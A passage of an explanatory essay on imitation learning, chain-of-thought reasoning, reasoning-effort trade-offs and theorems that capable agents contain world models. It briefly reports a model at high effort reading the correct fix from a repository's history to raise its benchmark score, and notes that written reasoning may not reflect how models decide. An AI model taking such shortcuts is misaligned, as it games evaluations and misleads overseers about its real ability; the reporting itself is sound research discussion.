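Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning is much safer than the H² bound suggests. Suppose the learner has n complete demonstrations and chooses from a set of |Π| candidate policies. Let R be the largest possible total reward in an episode, and let δ be the chance that the guarantee fails. The older analysis bounds the reward lost by about

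RH log(|Π|/δ) / n

while the new bound is

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon H no longer appears. If the total reward is bounded, as in a win-or-lose game, longer episodes don't require more demonstrations. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, not H².

The table gives the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee that the loss stays within a limit, assuming a million candidate policies and a 1% chance of failure. The limit is 0.1 when the total reward is at most 1, and 10 when every step can earn up to 1.

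| Steps per episode | Old bound, total reward at most 1 | New bound, total reward at most 1 | Old bound, up to 1 per step | New bound, up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,210 | 1,530 | 4,605 | 765 |
| 500 | 92,103 | 1,530 | 460,517 | 7,646 |
| 5,000 | 921,034 | 1,530 | 46 million | 76,455 |

The old bound has an unspecified constant, set to 1 here, so the growth down each column means more than any single entry.

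If a policy disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in nearly every episode, nearly every demonstration contradicts it, and training will reject it. The worst case in the older argument is therefore impossible, because it requires a policy's rare mistakes to be spread across nearly every episode and the training data to fail to expose them. The policies that training does not reject match the demonstrator from start to finish in almost all episodes. Until the first disagreement, the learner and the demonstrator are in the same situations, so the chance of any disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. In an episode with a disagreement, the learner loses at most R.

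The result requires a deterministic demonstrator, meaning one that always does the same thing in the same situation, and a set of candidate policies that contains the demonstrator's. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as a neural network normally does. If it has to learn a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with H and the quadratic dependence on H returns.

Training also has to use the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. It penalises the policy by log(1/p) for giving probability p to the demonstrator's action. Counting wrong actions instead gives a similar guarantee if the policy fits the data perfectly, but otherwise the remaining training error may be multiplied by H.

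Under these conditions DAgger has no general advantage. Foster and colleagues constructed a task with two states and two candidate policies in which no imitation method can get the loss below order H/n, even if it can query the demonstrator throughout. This doesn't contradict the kart and Mario results, because the learners there were simple linear controllers. The kart learner copied a human, and the Mario learner copied a planner that could see parts of the game's state that the learner could not, so very probably no candidate policy matched the demonstrator exactly.

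The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. They rescaled the rewards so that the demonstrator always averaged about 1. The loss did not grow with the horizon in Walker2d, and it shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data.

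The result was different for text, where a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. For a fixed number of demonstrations, its loss rose with the length of the answer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, and the weights of the demonstrator's network did grow with the length, which supports their explanation. A developer would still see the loss grow with the horizon, because the theorem removes the penalty for acting over many steps but not the difficulty of learning a harder skill.

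### Varied demonstrators and continuous actions

People rarely do the same thing every time. When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the loss generally shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations. If every step carries a reward, the number needed can grow with H² after all. Foster and colleagues proved that questioning the demonstrator does not help in general. The number needed grows linearly again if no single action matters much to the final outcome.

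In theory, imitation does worse at physical control. A robot's motor command is a number on a continuous scale, and a copy will almost never match it exactly. The learner therefore disagrees at least slightly with the demonstrator in practically every episode, so the argument behind the new bound doesn't apply.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these tiny differences can grow exponentially. Their main result covers stable systems, where the effect of a small push dies away by itself. Even there, on some tasks, the copy's error in use over H steps is at least about 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrator's data, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. If the system is unstable without the demonstrator's control, the factor can be 2^H with any learning method,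 or about a million after 20 steps.

The proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator that keeps it steady but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations look identical because neither demonstrator ever drifts sideways, so neither shows how it would correct a drift. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't be imitating either demonstrator. A learner that copies smoothly makes at least one of the systems unstable, and its first small error there then grows at every step.

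In a simulation of such a system, ordinary cloning performed worse as training went on, even while its error on unseen demonstrations fell. Purely random commands ended up outperforming every learned policy.

The lower bound for stable systems applies to policies that are smooth, have no memory and add at most a fixed kind of noise. Robotics engineers often use other kinds. "Action chunking", which commits the robot to several commands at a time, avoided the exponential growth in the simulation. Diffusion policies, which generate commands by gradually refining random noise, also did better than ordinary cloning. Engineers can also collect demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations, for example by adding noise to the demonstrator's movements. The worst case does not always occur, since cloning worked well on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

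Simchowitz and colleagues also point out that a learner that knew how the system responds to commands could consider only policies that keep it stable. This would avoid the compounding, though it might take an impractical amount of computation. In these tasks, then, the copying system loses something by having no world model.

### Less data than trial and error

One large advantage of imitation over reinforcement learning is that the learner doesn't have to discover good behaviour for itself. A learner that watches someone open the 28-digit lock once, for example, avoids millions of failed attempts.

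*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar gap for a task shaped like a branching tree. The learner goes left or right at each fork and incurs a loss only at the end of the last branch. If the tree has S states, any reinforcement learning method has total regret of at least order √(SN) over N episodes. The paper's imitation method can keep total regret to order ln S, however many episodes follow. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states, so √(SN) is about 1,000√N and ln S is about 14.

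The method gets more help than a cloned policy does, because at any fork it can query the loss that would follow each turn if the demonstrator took over from there. A single answer rules out half of the remaining tree. In this task, a plain demonstration would work just as well because the starting point and the branches never change. In less convenient environments, Sun and colleagues' guarantees still favour imitation, but by a polynomial factor rather than an exponential one.

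The experiments also tested plain copying. One task was to work out the structure of handwritten algebra from images, with only 400 sets of equations to learn from. Reinforcement learning alone attached about 26% of the symbols correctly, copying the demonstrator's actions reached 81%, and the full method reached 92%. In Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, standard reinforcement learning methods often made no progress because a random policy almost never reached the reward.

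A system that only imitates needs less data from its own experience than one that learns from reward, so by that measure the efficiency tax is negative. But the fair comparison is with the best planner, which could also learn from the demonstrations.

### Who pays for the demonstrations

Before a system can imitate a skill, another system or a person must acquire it. The Walker2d demonstrator trained for 500,000 steps with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and Sun and colleagues' demonstrators for the simulated bodies also came from reinforcement learning. The Mario demonstrator was a planner that could simulate exactly what each button press would do. The chess networks copied Stockfish, and some language models train on another model's reasoning traces.

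A developer who trains an expert by trial and error and then copies it once saves no effort overall. Imitation does save effort when the demonstrator already exists, as with experienced human drivers, or when many systems can learn from the same recordings.

The source of the demonstrations also matters for safety. Nobody has to build an artificial planner if people provide them, but if they come from an AI planner, the developer has already built the kind of system that imitation was meant to replace, even if they release only the copy.

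### The demonstrator as a ceiling

The guarantees for cloning and DAgger compare the learner with its demonstrator, not with the best possible policy. Foster and colleagues say the demonstrator can be any policy. If it is a weak chess player, a learner that copies it perfectly will play just as weakly.

Sun and colleagues trained a learner that beat its demonstrators by 25% at balancing a pole and by about 5% in two other tasks. It could depart from the demonstrators' choices because it was given estimates of how well each alternative would turn out and could favour the best. This goes beyond imitation, since someone or something has to estimate consequences during training. Two other methods need only recordings of behaviour, with or without scores attached.

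### Averaging out mistakes

A system that imitates many people can outperform each of them if they make different mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players choose the best move and the rest split evenly among six worse ones. A policy that matches these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most popular move plays it every time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea on chess. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in Lichess games by players below a certain rating. They varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the network favours its most probable move. Near zero, the network nearly always plays that move. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

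The low temperature is essential because, at the normal setting, the network reproduces a mixture of its demonstrators. Its expected score is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best of them. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. Winning chances rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by much more in a few positions, presumably those where an individual player might blunder.

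The demonstrators also have to make different mistakes. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the stronger group. Their explanation is that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. If most players share a misconception, the most popular move is wrong, and a low temperature makes the network play it more often.

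The method therefore raises the limit on performance from that of the best individual to something like the group's consensus. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no evidence that a network produced ideas its demonstrators could not have had. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classify this removal of errors as one of three ways to surpass the sources. The other two are selecting among skills and generalising them. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew different things, and again found that diversity in the data helps.

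### Asking for a high score

If the recordings include rewards, a developer can train a policy to predict the action from both the current state and the total reward the episode went on to earn. When the policy acts, the developer sets a high total reward as the target, and the policy takes the actions that usually preceded such totals in the data. This method, called return-conditioned supervised learning, needs no search or value function. Its best-known version is the Decision Transformer.

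Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when this succeeds. With unlimited data it finds the best policy if the environment's responses are deterministic, the developer asks for the right score, and the recordings include episodes that achieved it. With s for the state, a for the action and g for the target score, the trained policy chooses actions with probability

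π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is how often the demonstrators took the action, and the fraction is how much more common the score g was after that action than overall.

This method can fail when outcomes depend on chance, because a high score may reflect luck. Suppose one action always scores 0.9, while another scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Every recorded score of 1 came from the second action, so a policy asked for a score of 1 always chooses that action and averages 0.1. In this example, the developer could ask for 0.9 instead.

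Sometimes an imitating policy performs poorly whatever target it is given. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time, but the demonstrators chose it in only 10% of episodes. In the other 90%, they chose a bad action that succeeds 10% of the time. Successes with each action then make up 9% of all episodes. A policy that imitates these episodes with success as its target therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, although always picking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

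The method also has trouble combining good fragments from different episodes. Suppose some recorded episodes start at A, and those that reach a certain junction always turn the wrong way. Others start at B, reach the same junction and turn towards the reward. Together they show how to get from A to the reward, but no episode that began at A scored, so a policy that starts at A with a high target has nothing to copy. Q-learning handles this easily because it learns from the second group that the junction is valuable and passes that value back to A. It doesn't search when it acts, which suggests that the imitation method fails here because it doesn't learn from reward one step at a time, not because it doesn't plan in the moment.

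Even in a deterministic environment, good complete episodes can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example where the number of recordings needed grows as 10^(H/2) for episodes of H steps, reaching ten billion at 20 steps. A method that learns values only needs each useful step to appear somewhere in the recordings.

Tests on standard robotics data gave mixed results. In mazes where a four-legged robot had to combine pieces of many wandering routes, methods that learn values did much better. But the Decision Transformer beat them on a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, with only 25 human demonstrations. The value-learning methods caught up on a related pen task with 5,000 recordings from a trained expert.

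## Do language models need to reason step by step to perform well?

A language model does much worse at competition mathematics when it must answer immediately than when it can write out its reasoning first. The loss is smaller on science questions, and on software tasks it ranges from moderate to none. These losses don't directly measure the efficiency tax, because much of what models write before answering is calculation or checking rather than planning.

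Language models are the largest test of imitation so far. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people have written. This amounts to behaviour cloning with the writers as demonstrators. Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, and many current models write a long "chain of thought" before they answer.

### What writing makes possible

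A transformer passes each new token through a fixed number of layers once. As with the chess networks, this limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence in one pass. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result. Writing ten tokens therefore allows about ten times as many sequential steps.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that can write T tokens before answering can compute any function that a Boolean circuit with T gates can compute. The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers, stores numbers at a fixed precision, and represents each token as a list of numbers whose length grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Roughly, the transformer writes down the output of one gate at a time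 and looks back at earlier outputs when it needs them. When T grows polynomially with the input length, such transformers can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

With no written tokens, the same kind of transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, so on long enough inputs it can't tell whether an odd number of lights are on. If its precision can grow with the input, the limit rises to TC⁰, and the advantage of writing tokens then depends on TC⁰ ≠ P, which is believed but unproved. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) concludes that the number of written steps may have to grow in proportion to the input length for the transformer to solve many sequential problems. Writing steps doesn't make 3-SAT easy either, since the chain may still have to try every setting of the variables.

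Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, needed very few layers. The other three tasks were combining a series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. The networks needed many layers for these or failed altogether unless they wrote out their steps, in which case a few layers were enough.

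The theorem says that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

### A path that next-token training misses

A small puzzle from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how this can happen. The puzzle is a graph in which several separate paths of equal length lead away from a start node. Suppose there are two paths, 5→8→2→9→0 and 5→1→6→4→7. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (7), and has to write out the path 5→1→6→4→7.

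Only the choice between 8 and 1 is difficult. In ordinary training, the model predicts each token of the correct answer given the earlier ones. When it predicts the 6, the 1 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 1. It soon learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

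After that, the model can learn about finding the path only from the first choice. To get it right, the model has to trace back from 7 to 4, from 4 to 6 and from 6 to 1 before writing anything. If it gets only two of these three lookups right, it does no better than guessing. If the model had ten possible operations to try at each lookup, only one combination in a thousand would improve its predictions, so training provides no signal that the model is getting closer.

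The models failed as this account predicts. They learned to fit 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but in new graphs they found the right path about as often as if they had picked a path at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its wrong end. This happened with both transformers and Mamba, a different type of network.

This problem differs from the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. A program that checks a model's work and backtracks might correct an occasional wrong token, but here the model never learned to make the first choice, so there is no good prediction for the program to recover.

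Reversing the answer fixed the problem. A model that writes 7, 4, 6, 1, 5 needs one easy lookup per token, and even small models trained from scratch learned to do this. The reversed path works as a chain of thought because it puts the reasoning before the decision that depends on it.

### What later work found

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the puzzle reveals a basic flaw in next-token training. Standard training failed on graphs of only nine nodes, even after 100 million fresh examples. But the model could learn the task when he hid or replaced some of the answer tokens it sees in training, a common way of adding noise to data. With the 1 hidden, predicting the 6 requires part of the same backward trace, so the model trains on easier versions of the hard problem. His fixes worked on small graphs but less well as the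 graphs grew.

Training a model to predict several future tokens at once can also help. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a graph with two paths of five nodes each. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, while those trained to predict the next two reached 100%. On 3-SAT formulas, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with seven tokens, but it rose only from 60% to 65% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. All these models still wrote one token at a time when tested, so the weakness lay in how they were trained. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), however, multi-token training failed on a graph with five longer paths, which a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved perfectly.

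Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can trace a path without writing out the steps. They trained each model on paths of a single length and counted it as successful if it did detectably better than chance. A small transformer solved paths with three nodes after the start but failed at four, the length in the example above. GPT-4o, a far larger model, reached five after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples, with its reasoning switched off. Models trained to write out the backward trace solved paths of twenty, the longest tested, after just 20 training updates.

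The ceiling applies to what models discover during training, since models trained on paths of five steps could then handle paths of up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite a study in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long problems, traced at least 15 steps without writing them out.

The easy solution to this puzzle doesn't involve comparing alternatives, although people often describe the puzzle as a test of planning. Each node has only one predecessor, so following the path backwards means looking up one predecessor after another. The models lacked a way to do several lookups in a row.

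### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many commercial models now have an effort setting that controls how much they reason, so researchers can compare the same model at different levels of reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks. Two benchmarks ask for a single answer to each question, in competition mathematics (AIME 2026) or graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). In the other two, the model works as an agent, running commands in a terminal (Terminal-Bench) or repairing real software (SWE-Bench Pro). The table gives the percentage solved with reasoning off and at the highest effort tested.

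| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 → 99.7 | 82.4 → 93.1 | 66.3 → 82.0 | 43.2 → 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 → 97.0 | 72.6 → 89.8 | 60.7 → 74.2 | 52.3 → 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 → 96.7 | 64.0 → 90.0 | 39.3 → 70.8 | 40.9 → 56.8 |
| Inkling | 25.7 → 94.3 | 67.4 → 87.9 | 42.7 → 37.1 | 43.2 → 54.5 |

The software figures are rough because they come from one run on each of 44 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 solved half the tasks with or without reasoning, and GLM-5.2 solved slightly fewer with reasoning than without.

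A little reasoning often brings most of the gain. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.6-sol scored 55.3% with reasoning off and 96.7% at low effort, leaving only three more points for the higher settings to gain. On the science questions, it scored 91.0% at low effort, two points below its best score.

With reasoning off, a model can still work through steps in its visible answer, which may be why Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on the mathematics with reasoning off (79.7%) than at low effort (72.3%). The comparison can therefore understate how much step-by-step reasoning helps. It can also overstate the benefit, because these models learned to rely on long reasoning, and a model built to answer directly might lose less without it. Similarly, Leela's policy network might play better alone if someone had designed it to.

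Other comparisons also found that models scored higher with reasoning. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 37.6% to 21.8% on abstract visual puzzles without its reasoning budget. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that a coding agent based on the model HY4-Preview solved 23 of 45 tasks with reasoning and 18 without. This second result is weak evidence of a real difference. The agent lost nine tasks and gained four when reasoning was off, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if reasoning had no effect. Reasoning raised the agent's output from 17,500 to 43,900 tokens per task, but raised the price by only a third.

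### What the extra effort costs

Sun and colleagues measured the cost of unneeded effort by looking only at tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For such tasks on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest, partly because the highest setting used about twice as many model calls, each of which processed the growing history again.

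Switching reasoning off can cost more still. On tasks it could solve in both settings, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high with reasoning off. An agent that does not think before acting can compensate by trying things and looking at the results. That works in a terminal, where a failed command does little harm, but it would work much less well for a robot or a bank transfer.

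Some of the gain from high effort came from looking up the answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the software's history contained the correct repair. GPT-5.6-sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings, which was still 16 points higher than with reasoning off. The model's greater pursuit of a shortcut when it had more room to reason is a small example of what worries safety researchers.

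### Tasks where more reasoning adds little

Extra effort adds little when a task is already easy for the model. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra directed a robot that fitted two pairs of parts together. It succeeded in all five trials at low, medium and high effort, averaging nine to ten minutes at each level. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found that Opus 5 got the same scores at five effort levels on two programming tasks, while the cost of one rose from $1.00 at low effort to $2.71 at high. The researchers warn that tasks this easy can't show whether more effort would help on harder ones.

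More reasoning can also hurt performance. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests how well agents train other language models, found that GPT-5.1 Codex-Max did better at medium effort than at high. At high effort it used almost twice as many tokens and more often had to compress its history to fit its context window, which the researchers think explains the weaker results. A later model, GPT-5.3 Codex, did better at high effort but used 2.8 times as many tokens.

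A developer can save money by reserving high reasoning effort for the tasks that need it. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and retried at the highest only if the first answer failed a check. Every model did at least as well on every benchmark as it did with the highest effort throughout, and the typical saving was 25% on the mathematics and 42% on the science questions. Some of the improvement comes from having a second try, and the method needs a reliable way to check answers. When the models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did no better overall than if the level had been chosen at random.

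### Better training or longer thinking?

Comparing effort levels varies how much the same network computes, so it can't show how much of the result depends on the reinforcement learning that taught the model to use that computation well. In the most common form, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many solutions to a problem with a known answer, and training makes the ones that reach that answer more probable.

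*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. It used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

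Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the untrained model will almost certainly solve A and has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A.

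Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved on one benchmark. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the untrained model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that training had made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

Later experiments partly agree. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), on a test of only 30 problems, training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on single attempts by 2 percentage points but lowered it at 64 attempts. However, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL study, which argues that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the original could not solve even with extensive sampling. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language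 Models* (2025) controlled everything its models had learned beforehand and found real gains at 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were slightly harder than those the model already knew.

The disagreement may be mostly about which problems people train on. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce. Progress therefore requires problems that the model can already solve occasionally. Training on a sequence of such problems, each a little harder than the last, could improve a model considerably.

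For long tasks, reliability and ability are hard to separate. A model that gets each of 20 necessary steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but a user would reasonably say it had gained an ability.

Having 256 attempts helps only if something can pick out the correct one. With a perfect checker, sampling many attempts from the untrained model is a crude search, and training builds some of what that search finds into the policy, as MuZero's training does. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues that on some problems, it takes exponentially many short chains of reasoning to match a single long one.

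### Copying another model's reasoning

A smaller model can skip the trial and error by imitating chains of thought from a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released small models distilled from its reasoning model R1. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, often let a model solve problems it could not solve before, even with many attempts. As with imitation generally, the student learns from successes it would almost never have produced by itself.

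The student needs less training, but it still writes out its reasoning, so its answers still take longer to compute. To remove that extra computation, Xu and colleagues taught a small transformer to write the backward trace in the path-finding puzzle, then gradually removed the written steps. Without writing any steps, the model could then solve graphs with two paths of up to six nodes, twice the depth it had reached unaided, but this did not fully carry over to more complex graphs. Written reasoning can therefore be partly compressed into a single pass, much as chess networks absorb part of a search.

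A developer could distil a reasoning model such as R1 into a student model without using reinforcement learning on the student. But R1 learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, so the student still depends on a system trained on outcomes.

### When a chain of thought is planning

A chain of thought is planning only if it compares courses of action by their predicted consequences. A model that multiplies two large numbers by writing out the steps is not planning, because there is only one correct next step at each point. The same is true of evaluating a circuit or tracing a path backwards from its goal. The theory of written reasoning is clearest for these tasks.

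Other chains do compare alternatives. In Countdown, a model may try adding two numbers, find that it can no longer reach the target, and go back to multiply them instead. A coding agent may compare two repairs, predict that one would break other code, and choose the other. This is planning at decision time, done in words, and it needs no separate search program.

Sun and colleagues provide some evidence about the mixture. They had a language model sort each step of agents' work into ten broad categories, across 468 combinations of model and task. The largest change at higher effort was in evaluation, such as running a test or confirming that a result matched expectations. The agents checked more both on tasks they solved and on tasks they failed. Checking a finished repair isn't planning, though using the result to choose between repairs comes close.

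Agents can also have the information they need to plan and not use it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found that agents often search exhaustively even when their own map shows the next step, but that more reasoning reduced failed searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed an average of 3.4 of five tasks at its lowest reasoning effort and all five at its highest, using about the same number of tokens per solved task.

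A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how it chose its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting reasoning chains short and checking whether the answer changed, and concluded that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning. A model may also compare options internally without writing them down. A developer who wanted to allow calculation but forbid planning therefore could not rely on reading the text, and switching off written reasoning would remove both calculation and planning.

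## Does planning appear in systems that were not built to plan?

Planning can appear in systems that were not built to plan. A network that learned the puzzle Sokoban without a world model forms plans and revises them before it moves. Leela's chess network looks several moves ahead in a single pass, and language models sometimes choose a rhyme before they write the line that leads up to it. A theorem also shows that any agent competent at enough long tasks must contain an accurate model of its environment, although it doesn't show that the agent plans with that model.

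If a model-free system performs well because it has learned to plan internally, a small efficiency tax measured against a planner reflects only the efficiency lost by leaving out a built-in planning procedure. A system that didn't plan at all might do much worse.

### A theorem about capable agents

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent system can keep looking at its surroundings and reacting. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent good at many long tasks ends up with a model of the world, even if no one built one in.

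Their agent acts in an environment with a finite number of states, where it can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has fixed transition probabilities, the chances of moving to each possible next state. The agent sees the current state and receives a goal.

A goal can be a chain of subgoals to achieve in order, and the goal depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also offer alternatives, in which case its depth is that of the longest alternative. For example, if a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in ten set steps or find an engineer and report the fault, the goal depth is ten.

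For every goal of depth n or less, an agent with failure rate δ must have at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's chance of success. If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time.

Theorem 1 covers agents with n greater than 1. The agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

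√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action succeeds half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent matches the best possible success rate on goals of depth up to 101. The bound is then √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. If δ = 0.9, the agent may achieve as little as a tenth of the best success rate, and the bound rises to 0.22. The bound returns to 0.07 if the agent meets that lower standard on goals of depth 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails needs an accurate model to meet that standard on long goals.

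The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001 and n = 101, the error can be about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so an agent can meet the guarantee without distinguishing the event from one that never happens.

### How choices reveal probabilities

In the proof, the agent has to choose between two incompatible outcomes. For example, a robot might stand next to a stiff door that opens on some pushes and then swings shut again. An observer who wants to learn P, the chance that a push opens the door, gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot succeeds if it presses the red button now and the door opens at most k times in the next 50 pushes, or if it presses the blue button now and the door opens more than k times.

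After pressing either button, the robot does the same thing, which is to keep returning to the door and pushing it. A robot with no failures must therefore press the button for the likelier outcome. If P = 0.5, the door has a 56% chance of opening more than 24 times, so the robot presses blue when k is 24. It also has a 56% chance of opening at most 25 times, so the robot presses red when k is 25. The observer sees the choice switch at 25 and estimates P as 25/50. To make this estimate, the observer needs to see only the robot's first action for each value of k.

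In the formal count, these goals have a depth of 101. Each of the 50 pushes needs two subgoals, one for reaching and pushing the door and another for getting the required result, and the button adds one more. The bound of 0.07 is also the standard deviation of the share of heads in 50 tosses of a fair coin. That standard deviation shrinks with more tosses, which is why longer goals give more precise estimates.

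This proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the agent acts partly at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. A robot that picks the button by tossing a coin always has at least half the best chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. The bound is also looser, at about 0.11 in the example above.

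Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that don't act at random. The observer can ask the robot to choose between having the door open on the next push and having it stay shut for three pushes in a row. The robot should choose the first only if P is greater than (1 − P)³, that is, if P is above about 0.32. Repeating the choice with other numbers of pushes narrows the range further.

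The extension to partly hidden environments is less impressive than it first appears, because the goals concern the true state even where the agent can't see it. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. After choosing a button, it can wander at random, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually make all the pushes. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal in an environment where every state looked the same without knowing anything about that environment.

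### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Theorem 1 gives no useful bound when n is 1. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof, Richens and colleagues studied myopic agents, which are optimal for every goal about the next state but may fail at longer-term goals. Theorem 2 shows that the policy of such an agent puts no bound on any transition probability, so each one could still lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

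A myopic agent picks the action most likely to produce the requested state at the next step. If it goes left, an observer learns that left is at least as likely to work as right. But the agent would go left whether the chances were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.002 and 0.001.

So a myopic agent doesn't need a world model. This gives some theoretical support to training methods that remove the incentive to plan by rewarding only immediate results. But a myopic agent may still have a world model, like the myopic robot with a perfect map in the small maze.

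### Containing a model and planning with it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true if "model" means information about the environment that someone could extract from the agent's policy. But the agent might not run a search or predict the results of its actions, and they acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model.

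A robot could answer every question about the door from a giant table that lists the right button for each value of k. The observer would recover P from the table just as easily, even though the robot only looks up entries. The table would be impossibly large for a realistic range of goals, so a capable agent of reasonable size probably computes its answers somehow. This is a plausible argument that such an agent plans internally, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

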